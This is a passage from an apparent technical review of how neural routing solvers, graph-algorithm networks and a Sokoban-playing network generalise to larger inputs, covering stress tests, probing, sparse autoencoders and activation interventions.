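The main difficulty with using Concorde for the TSP is time. Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it took too long on maps of more than about 5,000 cities. Strong heuristics can replace it on larger maps. Liu and colleagues found that one of these, EAX, reached the optimum on every test map of 50 and 100 cities.

For the CVRP, whether LEHD appears to improve or worsen on larger instances can depend on the reference heuristic. Luo and colleagues measured it against LKH3 and found gaps of 3.65%, 3.31%, 3.18% and 4.91% at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 customers, so the gap shrank until instances reached five times the training size. It shrank because LKH3's routes got worse relative to those of another heuristic, HGS, whose lead over LKH3 grew from 0.5% at 100 customers to 2.2% at 1,000. Measured against HGS, LEHD's gaps are approximately 4.2%,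 4.5%, 5.1% and 7.2%, which grow with instance size.

### Larger graphs and saturated scores

A newer benchmark, SALSA-CLRS, has training graphs of at most 16 nodes and test graphs of up to 1,600, a ratio of 100 compared with 4 in CLRS-30. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) point out in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* that the SALSA-CLRS graphs are also sparser, so the algorithms need more steps to cross them.

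In their results for the Pointer Graph Network, a message-passing network, the size at which the network breaks down depends strongly on the measure. In the breadth-first search task, each node must point to the neighbour from which the search reached it. Eccentricity is the distance from a given node to the node farthest from it.

| Nodes | Breadth-first search: correct nodes | Breadth-first search: fully correct graphs | Eccentricity: correct graphs |
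|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

Breadth-first search never breaks down in this test if success means that 90% of nodes are correct, but it breaks down somewhere between 160 and 800 nodes if success means that half the graphs are entirely correct. Part of this difference arises because a single wrong node makes the whole graph count as wrong. If errors were independent, a network that is right on 99.6% of nodes would get all 160 right in about 53% of graphs. The measured 66% is higher because errors tend to fall in the same graphs.

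Here too, other properties can change with size. CLRS-30 mostly connects each pair of nodes with probability 0.5, so the average number of neighbours grows from 7.5 in a 16-node graph to 31.5 in a 64-node graph. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. In one test they doubled the graph from 16 to 32 nodes and kept four neighbours per node. In the other they kept 32 nodes and went from four neighbours to eight. For depth-first search, the network got 4% of the graphs fully right when only the number of nodes changed, and 82% when only the number of neighbours changed. For Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, the pattern reversed, with 53% and 4% respectively.

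A change in labels alone can make a network fail on larger graphs. CLRS-30 numbers the nodes of a graph with evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. A network that had learned depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, because their labels then ran only from 0 to 0.25.

These networks also don't follow a pattern called "accuracy on the line", which appears in some image-classification benchmarks. In those benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar images are also more accurate on shifted ones, and the relationship is close to linear. Where the pattern holds, a validation score, measured on held-out data from the training distribution, is by itself a good forecast of accuracy on shifted data.

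Mahdavi and colleagues found no such line, or one with a very different slope, in the algorithmic tasks they tested. On one task, finding the nodes whose removal would split a graph, every architecture scored 100% at the training size but between 69% and 88% on larger graphs. On another, copies of the same model all reached 99.5% in validation, but some scored about 60% on larger inputs and others about 80%. When all validation scores are near 100%, they can't be used to tell which models will do well on larger inputs. During training on the bridges task, accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to over 90% after the validation score had stopped improving.

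Routing gaps have no such ceiling, since even good solvers still differ at 100 cities. But the 2026 measurements by Askari and colleagues show that the solver that does better at 100 cities can do worse on larger instances, as with POMO and AM or the two versions of LEHD. An internal measurement could therefore add information where the ordinary score has reached its ceiling or is misleading.

### What stress tests miss and what they cost

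Testing a policy on progressively larger instances cannot show with certainty how it will perform above the largest size tested. The Pointer Graph Network computed eccentricity perfectly at up to 800 nodes, 50 times its training size, but dropped to 83% at 1,600, so a tester who stopped at 800 would have seen no behavioural warning of the drop.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid this problem with a network in which each node and edge is always in one of a small number of discrete states, and each node receives exactly one message per step. They can therefore list every possible transition and check that it matches the algorithm. If every transition matches, the network is correct on graphs of any size. Their network scored 100% at every size tested. The guarantee depends on this design and on training with the algorithm's intermediate steps. When they tried to learn breadth-first search without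 those steps, the network never reached a perfect validation score. Ordinary routing solvers have continuous activations, so their transitions can't be listed in this way.

Stress tests also miss layouts and hard cases that nobody thought to include, and they don't explain the failures they find. LEHD's gap of 5.41% on clustered maps doesn't show whether the cause is the short distances within clusters, the long jumps between them or something else, so it is little help in predicting the gap on a new layout.

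Computing the reference solutions takes most of the time. Luo and colleagues report that Concorde took 7.8 hours on one CPU to solve the 128 maps of 1,000 cities, almost four minutes per map, while LEHD solved them all in 1.6 minutes on a GPU. The hardware differs too much for an exact comparison. Concorde's time rose about fifteenfold between 500 and 1,000 cities, and it took 61 hours to solve 1,000 maps of the larger size. An automated search for hard cases that scored as many candidates would take about as long.

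Ranking solvers avoids this work. An internal measurement that only predicts which of two routing solvers will do better at 1,000 cities would therefore replace a test that takes minutes. It would be more useful when reference solutions are slow to compute, or when a trial at the new scale is expensive or dangerous, as it can be with a robot.

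## Reading features from a routing solver's activations

Two studies from 2025 looked in the activations of routing solvers for knowledge that a person could recognise. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to AM, POMO and LEHD, while Narad and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a solver with AM's design. Both groups found geometric information, but only Zhang and colleagues compared activations across map sizes and linked them to size generalisation.

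### Probing for distance and for the right next city

The first probe predicts the distance between the current city and a candidate for the next one. The second, which is closer to the solver's decision, tests whether the embeddings separate the city that an optimal tour visits next from the nearest city.

To build examples for the second probe, Zhang and colleagues solved each random map exactly and with a greedy rule that always moves to the nearest unvisited city. They then looked for a city from which the two tours go to different next cities. If the optimal tour goes from city 4 to city 3 and the greedy tour goes from city 4 to city 5, the pair (4, 3) becomes a positive example and (4, 5) a negative one. Because a map can have several optimal tours, they solved it again with the leg from 4 to 5 forced, and again with the leg from 4 to 3 forbidden. The labels are right if both changes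 lengthen the best tour.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly drawn optimal choice above a randomly drawn greedy one. A classifier given only the distance between the two cities reaches 0.64, so a probe must beat 0.64, rather than the chance level of 0.5, to be informative.

The table gives scores for solvers trained and probed on 100-city maps. The probes used the last embeddings before the output, and in the columns marked "with products" they also received the products of the two cities' embeddings.

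| Solver | Distance, R² | Distance with products, R² | Optimal or greedy, AUROC | Optimal or greedy with products, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.215 | 0.968 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO | 0.201 | 0.897 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The products matter for AM and POMO because their decoders multiply embeddings to compute attention scores, so the decoder may be able to use distance even if a plain linear probe can't find it. LEHD's decoder makes each candidate's distance from the current city easy to read, but not other distances. On 20-city maps, the probe's R² was 0.94 for distance from the current city and 0.09 for distance between two unvisited cities.

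In all three solvers, distance is easiest to read after the first attention layer and slightly harder in later ones. Optimal and greedy choices mostly become easier to tell apart with depth. Without products, AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 across AM's encoder, from 0.62 to 0.79 across POMO's, and from 0.72 to 0.85 across LEHD's decoder.

### Do probe scores follow tour quality?

Zhang and colleagues point out that the AUROC scores rank the three solvers correctly by tour quality at 100 cities. The scores predict the ranking on larger maps less well. In Askari and colleagues' measurements at 1,000 cities, LEHD is best, AM second and POMO last, but both AUROC columns rank POMO above AM. The distance probe with products ranks AM first. Only the distance probe without products gives the right order, and it separates AM from POMO by just 0.014. With only three solvers, one correct ranking out of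 four is weak evidence that these scores predict performance on larger maps.

Zhang and colleagues also probed the 100-city solvers on 200-city maps. With products, AUROC was still 0.76 for AM and 0.80 for POMO, and it rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for LEHD. Yet POMO's gap is about five times as large at 200 cities as at 100, and AM's nearly doubles, so the probe score did not reflect their decline in performance.

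One likely reason is that they fitted new probes to the 200-city embeddings. A new probe can adapt to embeddings that have shifted, but the solver's decoder still uses the weights it learned at 100 cities. Applying the 100-city probe unchanged to larger maps would more closely match how the solver uses the embeddings.

On the CVRP, probe scores also don't correlate strongly with final performance, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted a probe to predict whether two customers share a route in a near-optimal solution. On 100-customer instances, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 for AM, 0.86 for LEHD and 0.80 for POMO, although AM is not the best of the three at solving the problem.

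### Coefficient-significance probing

A probe's overall score doesn't show where in the embedding the information lies. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined the individual coefficients of each probe, a method they call coefficient-significance probing. For a current city i and a candidate j, the distance probe is

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{128} \beta_k\, h_{i,k} + \sum_{k=1}^{128} \beta_{128+k}\, h_{j,k}$$

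where h_{i,k} is the k-th number in the embedding of city i. The probe for optimal and greedy choices passes a sum of the same form through a logistic function to get a probability. The method then takes three steps.

1. Fit the probe and record all 256 coefficients.
2. Test whether each coefficient differs from zero by more than chance would explain.
3. Rank the dimensions by the absolute size of their coefficients.

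With 256 coefficients, about 13 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and sets a cutoff that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. LEHD's main dimensions remained significant.

The solvers distribute information very differently. LEHD has strong activations in fewer than 20 fixed dimensions, often with values in the tens. AM and POMO spread activity across the embedding, and no value exceeds 4 in magnitude. LEHD's probe coefficients also become more concentrated in a few dimensions as training proceeds.

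The size of a coefficient is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. A dimension with values ten times larger needs a coefficient a tenth as large to have the same effect on the prediction. When two dimensions are correlated, the fit can also shift weight from one to the other with little change in accuracy.

### Comparing the key dimensions at two sizes

To study size generalisation, Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of solver versions trained on 20-city maps, at both 20 and 100 cities. LEHD's top two dimensions and their order stayed the same (31 then 69 for distance, and 31 then 97 for optimal or greedy choices). The top two changed for AM and POMO on both tasks.

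They then ran AM and POMO on 21-city maps, which are very close to the training maps, and found that both solvers reused some of their dimensions. They conclude that a solver generalises when it keeps using the same dimensions for the same knowledge, and that it deteriorates when this matching becomes disorganised.

Their published lists of the top five dimensions show a less clear pattern. The table shows how many of the top five at 20 cities are also in the list for the larger size. A dimension counts as a match only if it belongs to the current city in both lists or to the candidate city in both lists.

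| Solver | Distance, 21 cities | Distance, 100 cities | Optimal or greedy, 21 cities | Optimal or greedy, 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| POMO | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LEHD | – | 2 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 |

On the distance task, POMO keeps as many of its top five dimensions at 100 cities as LEHD does, though in a different order. At 21 cities, AM and POMO each keep only half of theirs. One extra city can hardly have reorganised either network, so much of this turnover probably comes from noise in the estimates. AM's five largest distance coefficients all lie between 0.071 and 0.092, so small errors could reorder them. LEHD's top two coefficients on the other task are 4.5 and 4.1, far above the third at 1.4, so their rank is much less sensitive to noise. Refitting the probes on a fresh sample of 20-city maps would show how much turnover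 to expect when the size doesn't change.

A dimension can also appear in both lists but contribute differently in each. AM's dimension 101 is among the top five for distance at both 20 and 21 cities, but its coefficient is −0.08 at 20 cities and +0.08 at 21.

The CVRP results contradict the proposed rule more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained AM and LEHD at 20 customers and compared them at 20 and 100. For the total demand of two customers, AM kept four of its top five dimensions and LEHD kept two. For whether two customers share a route, AM kept one and LEHD kept none. By the reuse rule, AM should generalise better than LEHD. Yet Askari and colleagues found that LEHD had the smallest gap of four solvers in all seven layouts at 200 customers, and in six of the seven at 500 and at 1,000. Those solvers were trained at a different size, so the comparison is indirect, but it does not support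 reuse as a general sign of size generalisation.

### LEHD's two key dimensions

Dimensions 31 and 97 also stood out in a version of LEHD trained on 100-city maps. Zhang and colleagues kept only these two of the 128 dimensions in this model's final embeddings and let it build tours as usual.

| Cities | Gap with all 128 dimensions | Gap with only 31 and 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57% | 0.65% |
| 200 | 0.86% | 0.93% |
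| 500 | 1.56% | 1.81% |
| 1,000 | 3.17% | 3.56% |

At 100 cities, keeping dimensions 21 and 123 instead gave a gap of 184%, and keeping 7 and 78 gave 384%. For comparison, visiting the cities in random order would give a gap of about 570%. But keeping dimensions 32 and 97 gave a gap of 0.75%, so the best pair is not unique. This fits the earlier ablation, in which setting 31 and 97 to zero raised the gap to 60.43%.

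Askari and colleagues describe earlier interpretability work on routing solvers as exclusively correlational. That is too strong, because removing dimensions and measuring the tours is a causal test of whether the solver uses them. But the test covers only the final layer, where the decision is almost complete. LEHD turns each candidate's final embedding into a score with a linear formula:

$$s_j = w \cdot h_j + c$$

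The score depends on the embedding only through its component along w. In any solver with this kind of output layer, keeping only that component therefore preserves every decision exactly, at every map size. LEHD is unusual only in that w lies almost entirely within two of the embedding's 128 dimensions. The result shows where in the embedding LEHD's decision is represented, but not how the earlier layers compute it.

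LEHD also continues to rely on the two dimensions for its decisions as its performance worsens. Keeping only dimensions 31 and 97 raises the gap by a relative 8% to 16% at every size tested, with no upward trend. Over the same range, the full model's gap grows more than fivefold. A forecast that LEHD will keep using the same dimensions on larger maps would be correct, but it could not predict this growth or the size at which LEHD breaks down.

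### A training penalty for sparser embeddings

If relying on a few dimensions helps LEHD to generalise, training it to use fewer should help more. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty, weighted by a factor λ, to LEHD's training loss to favour sparse final-layer embeddings. They trained on 100-city maps and measured gaps at three sizes and on the real-world instances of TSPLIB.

| λ | 100 cities | 200 cities | 1,000 cities | TSPLIB |
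|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.57% | 0.86% | 3.17% | 5.26% |
| 0.000001 | 0.58% | 0.88% | 2.87% | 4.94% |
| 0.00001 | 0.57% | 0.86% | 2.93% | 4.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.57% | 0.73% | 2.97% | 5.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.57% | 0.82% | 3.05% | 8.61% |

All four penalties reduced the gap at 1,000 cities, by 4% to 9% of its value, but the benefit shrank with each increase in the penalty. The weakest penalty also made the 200-city tours slightly worse, and the strongest raised the TSPLIB gap by more than half. If sparsity were the main cause of size generalisation, one would expect the benefit at 1,000 cities to grow at least somewhat as the penalty rose from its weakest setting.

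These figures also don't show how much LEHD's gap varies between training runs with different random seeds, so part of the improvement could be chance. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't recommend the penalty for all solvers. Retraining LEHD on clustered maps had a much larger effect, cutting the gap on maps of 1,000 uniformly distributed cities by 45% in tests by Askari and colleagues.

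### Boundary, cluster and separator features

Narad and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to search for features without choosing them in advance. They first trained a solver with AM's design by reinforcement learning on 100-city maps, until its tours were within about 1% of optimal. They then ran the solver on 100,000 maps from the training distribution, recorded the output of its last encoder layer, and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct that output.

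They tried 24 settings, which varied the size of the dictionary, the share of features that could be active at once and the strength of an extra sparsity penalty. The chosen version reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly. To interpret a feature, they overlaid ten maps in one plot and coloured every city by how strongly the feature responded to it. Three types recurred:

- **Boundary features** respond to cities on or near the convex hull.
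- **Cluster features** respond to cities in dense regions.
- **Separator features** respond along a straight or curved line that divides the map.

All three could plausibly help a solver build a good tour. For example, boundary features could help it keep the hull's corners in order, and cluster features could help it finish one cluster before moving to the next. Whether the solver uses the features this way is unknown, because Narad and colleagues left ablation and patching to future work.

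They also list reasons to doubt that the features come from the solver alone. They chose the settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, which favours features that match human expectations. A different dictionary size, layer or random seed might produce different features. The autoencoder could also reflect the layout of the training maps. For example, a feature that marks the edge of the square might appear in an untrained network too, because cities near the edge have extreme coordinates. Training a second autoencoder on an untrained solver would test this.

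Narad and colleagues did most of their analysis on uniform 100-city maps. They say one purpose of such work is to predict failures, but they leave tests at 50 to 500 cities and on other layouts to later studies.

Those tests will have to separate changes in the solver from changes in the maps. The study averages a feature's response over all the cities in a map. On uniform maps, the number of hull corners grows only with the logarithm of the number of cities, so hull corners make up a smaller share of the cities on larger maps. The average response of a perfect boundary feature would therefore fall as maps grew, even if the feature still worked as it did at 100 cities.

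### How close these studies come to a forecast

The comparison of key dimensions is a diagnosis rather than a prediction, because it uses activations from 100-city maps to explain how a solver trained on 20 cities behaves on them. It can also take longer than a stress test. The probe for optimal and greedy choices needs exact solutions at the new size, and Zhang and colleagues took two to three days to compute them for 10,000 maps of 100 cities. Anyone who has those solutions can measure the solver's optimality gap directly. The comparison also covers only three solvers. The sparse-autoencoder study stays within the training scale, but it makes no prediction about larger maps.

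A limited literature search found no study that measures a routing solver's features at its training size alone and tests whether they predict its gap at larger sizes. The closest work is *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026), which trains probes to identify the city whose removal would shorten the optimal tour the most, and compares probe accuracy with solver quality. One experiment covers seven published solvers on 100-city maps. It defines accuracy as the share of maps on which the right city is among the probe's first five choices, so guessing would give 5%.

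| Solver | Type | Gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | Refines a whole tour from noise | 0.24% | 93% |
| POMO | Constructive | 0.37% | 70% |
| Sym-NCO | Constructive | 0.38% | 83% |
| LEHD | Constructive | 0.56% | 40% |
| GCN-Heatmap | Scores all legs at once | 1.57% | 73% |
| RRNCO | Constructive, trained on road distances | 3.82% | 83% |
| AM | Constructive | 4.57% | 60% |

Even at this single size, the rank correlation between solver quality and probe accuracy is only about 0.41. Using probe accuracy to rank AM, POMO and LEHD at 1,000 cities would reverse their true order.

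LEHD probably scored low because the probe read only the output of its one-layer encoder, while most of its computation takes place in the decoder. Narad and colleagues warn that this may understate what LEHD represents. Probe scores can't rank the solvers fairly when they come from different stages of computation. The accuracies are also rough, since each of the three test splits contained only ten maps.

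Narad and colleagues' experiments on single architectures are more useful for designing a forecast. During training, probe accuracy sometimes continued to improve after tour length had almost stopped improving. They also prepared versions of RRNCO with similar tour quality but different mixtures of supervised and reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy was highest when a short period of supervised learning came before a longer period of reinforcement learning. In both cases, probe accuracy differed between networks that produced tours of similar quality at the training size. Nobody has yet tested whether those differences predict performance on larger maps.

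The five versions of LEHD trained with different sparsity penalties would allow a small test of this kind. Their gaps are almost identical at 100 cities but range from 2.87% to 3.17% at 1,000. A researcher could measure how strongly each version concentrates its probe coefficients in a few dimensions at 100 cities, use that to predict the order of the gaps at 1,000, and compare the predicted order with the published one. They would need several training runs at each penalty strength to tell whether such small differences are real.

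## Identifying a policy's strategy by intervening on its activations

A probe can accurately read a property from activations that the policy hardly uses. For example, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes two probes fitted to a network that plays a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One probe predicted the player's future moves with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72%. The other predicted the boxes' future moves with an F1 score of 86%. The researchers then edited the activations so that each probe would predict a different move. The network's behaviour changed to match in 49% of cases for the box probe, but in only 7% for the player probe.

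Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure for deciding whether a network really plans:

1. Fit probes for the concepts that a plan would need.
2. Watch the decoded plan form and change as the network computes.
3. Edit the plan inside the network and check whether its behaviour follows.

Askari and colleagues apply the same combination of probing and intervention to AM, POMO and LEHD.

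### The fixed sweep of AM and POMO

The analysis of AM and POMO starts with finished tours. It tracks the angle between the line from the starting city to the second city and the line from the starting city to the current one. Averaged over many maps, this angle moves steadily clockwise for POMO and anti-clockwise for AM. LEHD and L2C-Insert show no consistent direction.

A second measure divides the cities into nested layers. The outermost layer is the convex hull of all the cities, the next is the hull of the cities that remain, and so on. A tour oscillates when it leaves the outermost band of layers, reaches the inner half and returns. Tours from AM and POMO oscillate more than those from the other solvers, and the difference grows with map size.

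The direction of the sweep can't explain poor tours, because a closed tour has the same length in either direction. The oscillations are a more plausible source of extra length. If a solver went clockwise on half the maps and anti-clockwise on the rest, averaging over maps would hide its sweep.

To see where the pattern comes from, Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered cities. The retrained version oscillated within each cluster before moving to the next, but still swept clockwise. On clustered 500-city maps, its gap was 24.7%, compared with 43.5% for the original, and its hull-order violations fell from 59.5% to 3%. Its gap was smaller than the original's in all seven layouts at 500 cities, but larger in four of them at 100 cities. Both versions sweep clockwise, so the sweep alone cannot predict how badly a solver will do at 500 cities.

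### LEHD's look-ahead

For LEHD, Askari and colleagues fitted linear probes that score every unvisited city to predict which one LEHD will visit a given number of steps later, with a separate probe for each layer and number of steps. The table shows how often LEHD visited the city with the highest score, using probes on the fifth of its six decoder layers. The last two columns cover only decisions in which LEHD did not move to the nearest unvisited city.

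| Steps ahead | 50 cities | 100 cities | 500 cities | 100 cities, not nearest | 500 cities, not nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 86.0% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 58.1% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 32.9% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 17.4% |

High accuracy one step ahead is unsurprising, because LEHD computes its choice from the last layer with a linear formula. Accuracy of about 80% two steps ahead is more informative. LEHD's accuracy fades after four or five steps, while accuracy for AM and POMO drops sharply beyond the first.

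Good tours often move to the nearest city, so a probe could score well just by ranking cities by distance. The last two columns address this possibility. Accuracy falls when the nearest city is not the correct next one, but it remains well above chance for a choice among dozens of cities.

### Steering LEHD towards its second choice

The steering experiment tests whether LEHD uses this information. Let a be the city LEHD prefers at some step and a′ its second choice.

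1. Force LEHD to take a′, let it continue greedily, and record the cities it visits two to five steps ahead.
2. Return to the original step and edit the representations of those later cities, so that the probes rate them as more likely to come up at those steps.
3. Leave the representations of a and a′ unedited, and let LEHD score its options again.

If r is a city's representation and w is the probe's weight vector, the edit is

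$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

which raises the probe's score for that city by exactly α. With z for LEHD's scores before the softmax, the effect is

$$\Delta G = \big[z_{\text{edited}}(a') - z_{\text{edited}}(a)\big] - \big[z_{\text{clean}}(a') - z_{\text{clean}}(a)\big]$$

A positive value means the edit raised LEHD's odds of choosing a′ over a. An increase of 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

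A random-direction control changed the same representations by the same amount in random directions, and a random-horizon control edited the same number of cities from other, more distant steps. Steering along the probe directions shifted LEHD's preference towards a′, while the controls left its decision essentially unchanged. The effect therefore depends on both the direction of the edit and which cities are edited. On the CVRP with 100 customers, steering again had a larger average effect than either control.

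### Can an edit work for the wrong reason?

Editing a network's activations may put it into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is common across many kinds of intervention, and that the altered state can activate hidden pathways while still producing the behaviour the researcher expected.

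Askari and colleagues checked how far their edits moved LEHD's representations. The changes were modest at the main setting (α = 5), where the edited vectors were 6% longer than the originals and had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give a reason not to rely on such checks. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. Two standard measures of distance from normal activations, taken at the point of the edit, identified these interventions with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 on one task and at most 0.62 on the other. Askari and colleagues used different measures, but theirs also cover only the edited representation, not its effects in later layers.

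It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and two Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% for one type of intervention on one task, but that type searches for any edit that produces the desired answer. Askari and colleagues fitted their probe directions to predict LEHD's route and did not optimise them to change its decision, so the risk is probably lower in their case.

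Another of their experiments avoids the problem by moving cities instead of editing activations. They kept a′ in place and moved each of the next four cities on its route closer to the city before it. LEHD's preference shifted towards a′. Moving the cities further apart, moving them in random directions or moving a much later city had no meaningful effect. POMO also shifted towards a′, but far less. Every input was an ordinary map, so LEHD's decisions depend on the positions of cities several steps ahead. This experiment doesn't identify the representation responsible, so the steering result is still needed.

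### Patching the starting city

The look-ahead covers only a few steps, so something else must guide the rest of LEHD's tour. Askari and colleagues tested the role of the starting city with the patch described earlier, which replaces the starting city's embedding with that of a visited city. They grouped the results by the angle between the real and substituted starting cities, as seen from the current city.

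They then compared the order of the remaining cities before and after the change. The score is the length of the longest sequence of cities that appears in the same order in both routes, as a share of the route's length. For example, the orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-3-2-4-5 share a sequence of four cities (such as 1-2-4-5) and score 0.8. The "reversed" columns compare the new route with the original read backwards.

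| Angle | LEHD, same order | POMO, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.769 | 0.963 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 60–90° | 0.612 | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.036 |
| 120–150° | 0.428 | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.042 |
| 150–180° | 0.391 | 0.963 | 0.544 | 0.052 |

When the substituted start lies in the opposite direction, LEHD tends to visit the remaining cities in reverse order. This suggests that it uses the direction of the starting city to keep the return leg short. POMO's route hardly changes, whichever direction the substituted start lies in.

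AM complicates the contrast because it sweeps like POMO and has a similar design, but it responds to the patch. Between steps 20 and 45, its agreement with the original order fell from 0.63 at the smallest angles to 0.38 at the largest. POMO's stability doesn't extend to the CVRP. When Askari and colleagues patched the depot on 500-customer instances, POMO's agreement was only 0.17 even at the smallest angles.

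### What the 100-city findings predict about 500 cities

Someone who knew only the 100-city findings could reasonably have predicted that LEHD would lose less quality on larger maps than AM and POMO. LEHD's choices depend on the next few cities and the direction home, which should work much the same way on a larger map, whereas AM and POMO follow a pattern that spans the whole map. The prediction would have been right, but so would one based on LEHD having the smallest gap at 100 cities.

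The findings don't predict that AM will overtake POMO. Both solvers sweep, both oscillate and neither shows much look-ahead, yet POMO's gap grows far more than AM's between 100 and 500 cities. They do respond differently to start-city patching. Between the smallest and largest angles, agreement falls by 0.38 for LEHD, 0.25 for AM and not at all for POMO, which matches their order at 500 cities. But this measurement was picked from many after the results were known, and AM's figure covers only part of the tour, so the link is a hypothesis to test on other solvers.

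None of the findings shows the size at which a policy breaks down. POMO sweeps even at 100 cities, where its gap is under 1%, and we can't tell from the description of the sweep at what size it starts to make tours much worse. The growth in oscillations on larger maps helps to explain POMO's decline, but Askari and colleagues measured it on those same maps, so it doesn't predict the decline in advance.

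LEHD's look-ahead has the same limitation. Its accuracy three steps ahead falls from 58% at 100 cities to 44% at 500, while the gap nearly triples. Between 50 and 100 cities, both within LEHD's training scale, accuracy falls only from 60.5% to 58.1%. If it kept falling by the same amount with each doubling, it would be about 53% at 500.

### A faithful copy that doesn't break down

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write readable programs that together imitate a solver. Each program scores the candidate cities by a rule, such as favouring isolated cities early, and a small neural network weights the programs at each step. On 100-city problems, the copy of POMO chose the same next city as POMO 94.1% of the time, and the copy of LEHD matched LEHD's choice 94.7% of the time.

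At 500 cities, the POMO copy's tours were 14.6% shorter than POMO's, while the LEHD copy's were 4.9% longer than LEHD's. If LEHD's gap on these maps was about 1.6%, as in the tests by Askari and colleagues, then POMO's gap was about 34% and its copy's about 15%. A forecast based on the POMO copy would then have been less than half of POMO's actual gap. For LEHD, the forecast would have been too high, at nearly 7%.

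Duan and colleagues suggest that the POMO copy does better because its rules depend less on map size than POMO's embeddings do. If so, the copy reproduces POMO's decisions at 100 cities but omits the part that fails at 500. An account of a policy can predict such a failure only if it includes the quantities that change with size, even if they have little effect on decisions at the training scale.

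### Planning in a Sokoban network

The Sokoban network is more likely to yield such an account because researchers have traced its strategy to particular weights. Its training levels are 10 × 10 grids with a wall around the edge and four boxes. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights (kernels) at every square, and it runs them three times before each move.

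In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its plan in what they call path channels, each of which holds one number per square. A high value in a "right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right, and other channels do the same for the player's moves. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box and player channels redirected the player in 88% of cases.

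The kernels between these channels build the plan by extending each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

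The network did not reliably solve larger levels, although its kernels work the same way at every square and the mechanism might therefore be expected to work on a board of any size. The original output layer accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so the 2024 study replaced it with a small readout. In a collection of levels from another source, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 that fitted within 10 × 10, but only 64 of the 484 that were longer than 10 squares in both dimensions. On simple zig-zag levels, it succeeded at every size up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, even with extra time to compute.

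A stress test had already found the failure when the later paper explained it using activations from an oversized 40 × 40 level. On that level, the values in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

The mechanism did, however, point to a successful repair. If paths fade because the kernels are too weak, strengthening them should extend the network's reach. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 raised the limit on zig-zag levels to 25 × 25. It also let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of another level that it had previously managed only at 20 × 20. Scaling other sets of weights worked less well. The repair has limits too, since paths still faded on much larger levels, and a factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on the 40 × 40 level. (The paper's main text credits 1.4 with solving a 40 × 40 level,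 but its appendix gives 1.2 for the success and shows 1.4 failing.)

The same mechanism could in principle have produced a forecast. Suppose the value in a path channel shrinks by a constant factor r with each square, and the network can no longer extend the path once the value falls below a fraction θ of its initial strength. The longest reach is then

$$d = \frac{\ln \theta}{\ln r}$$

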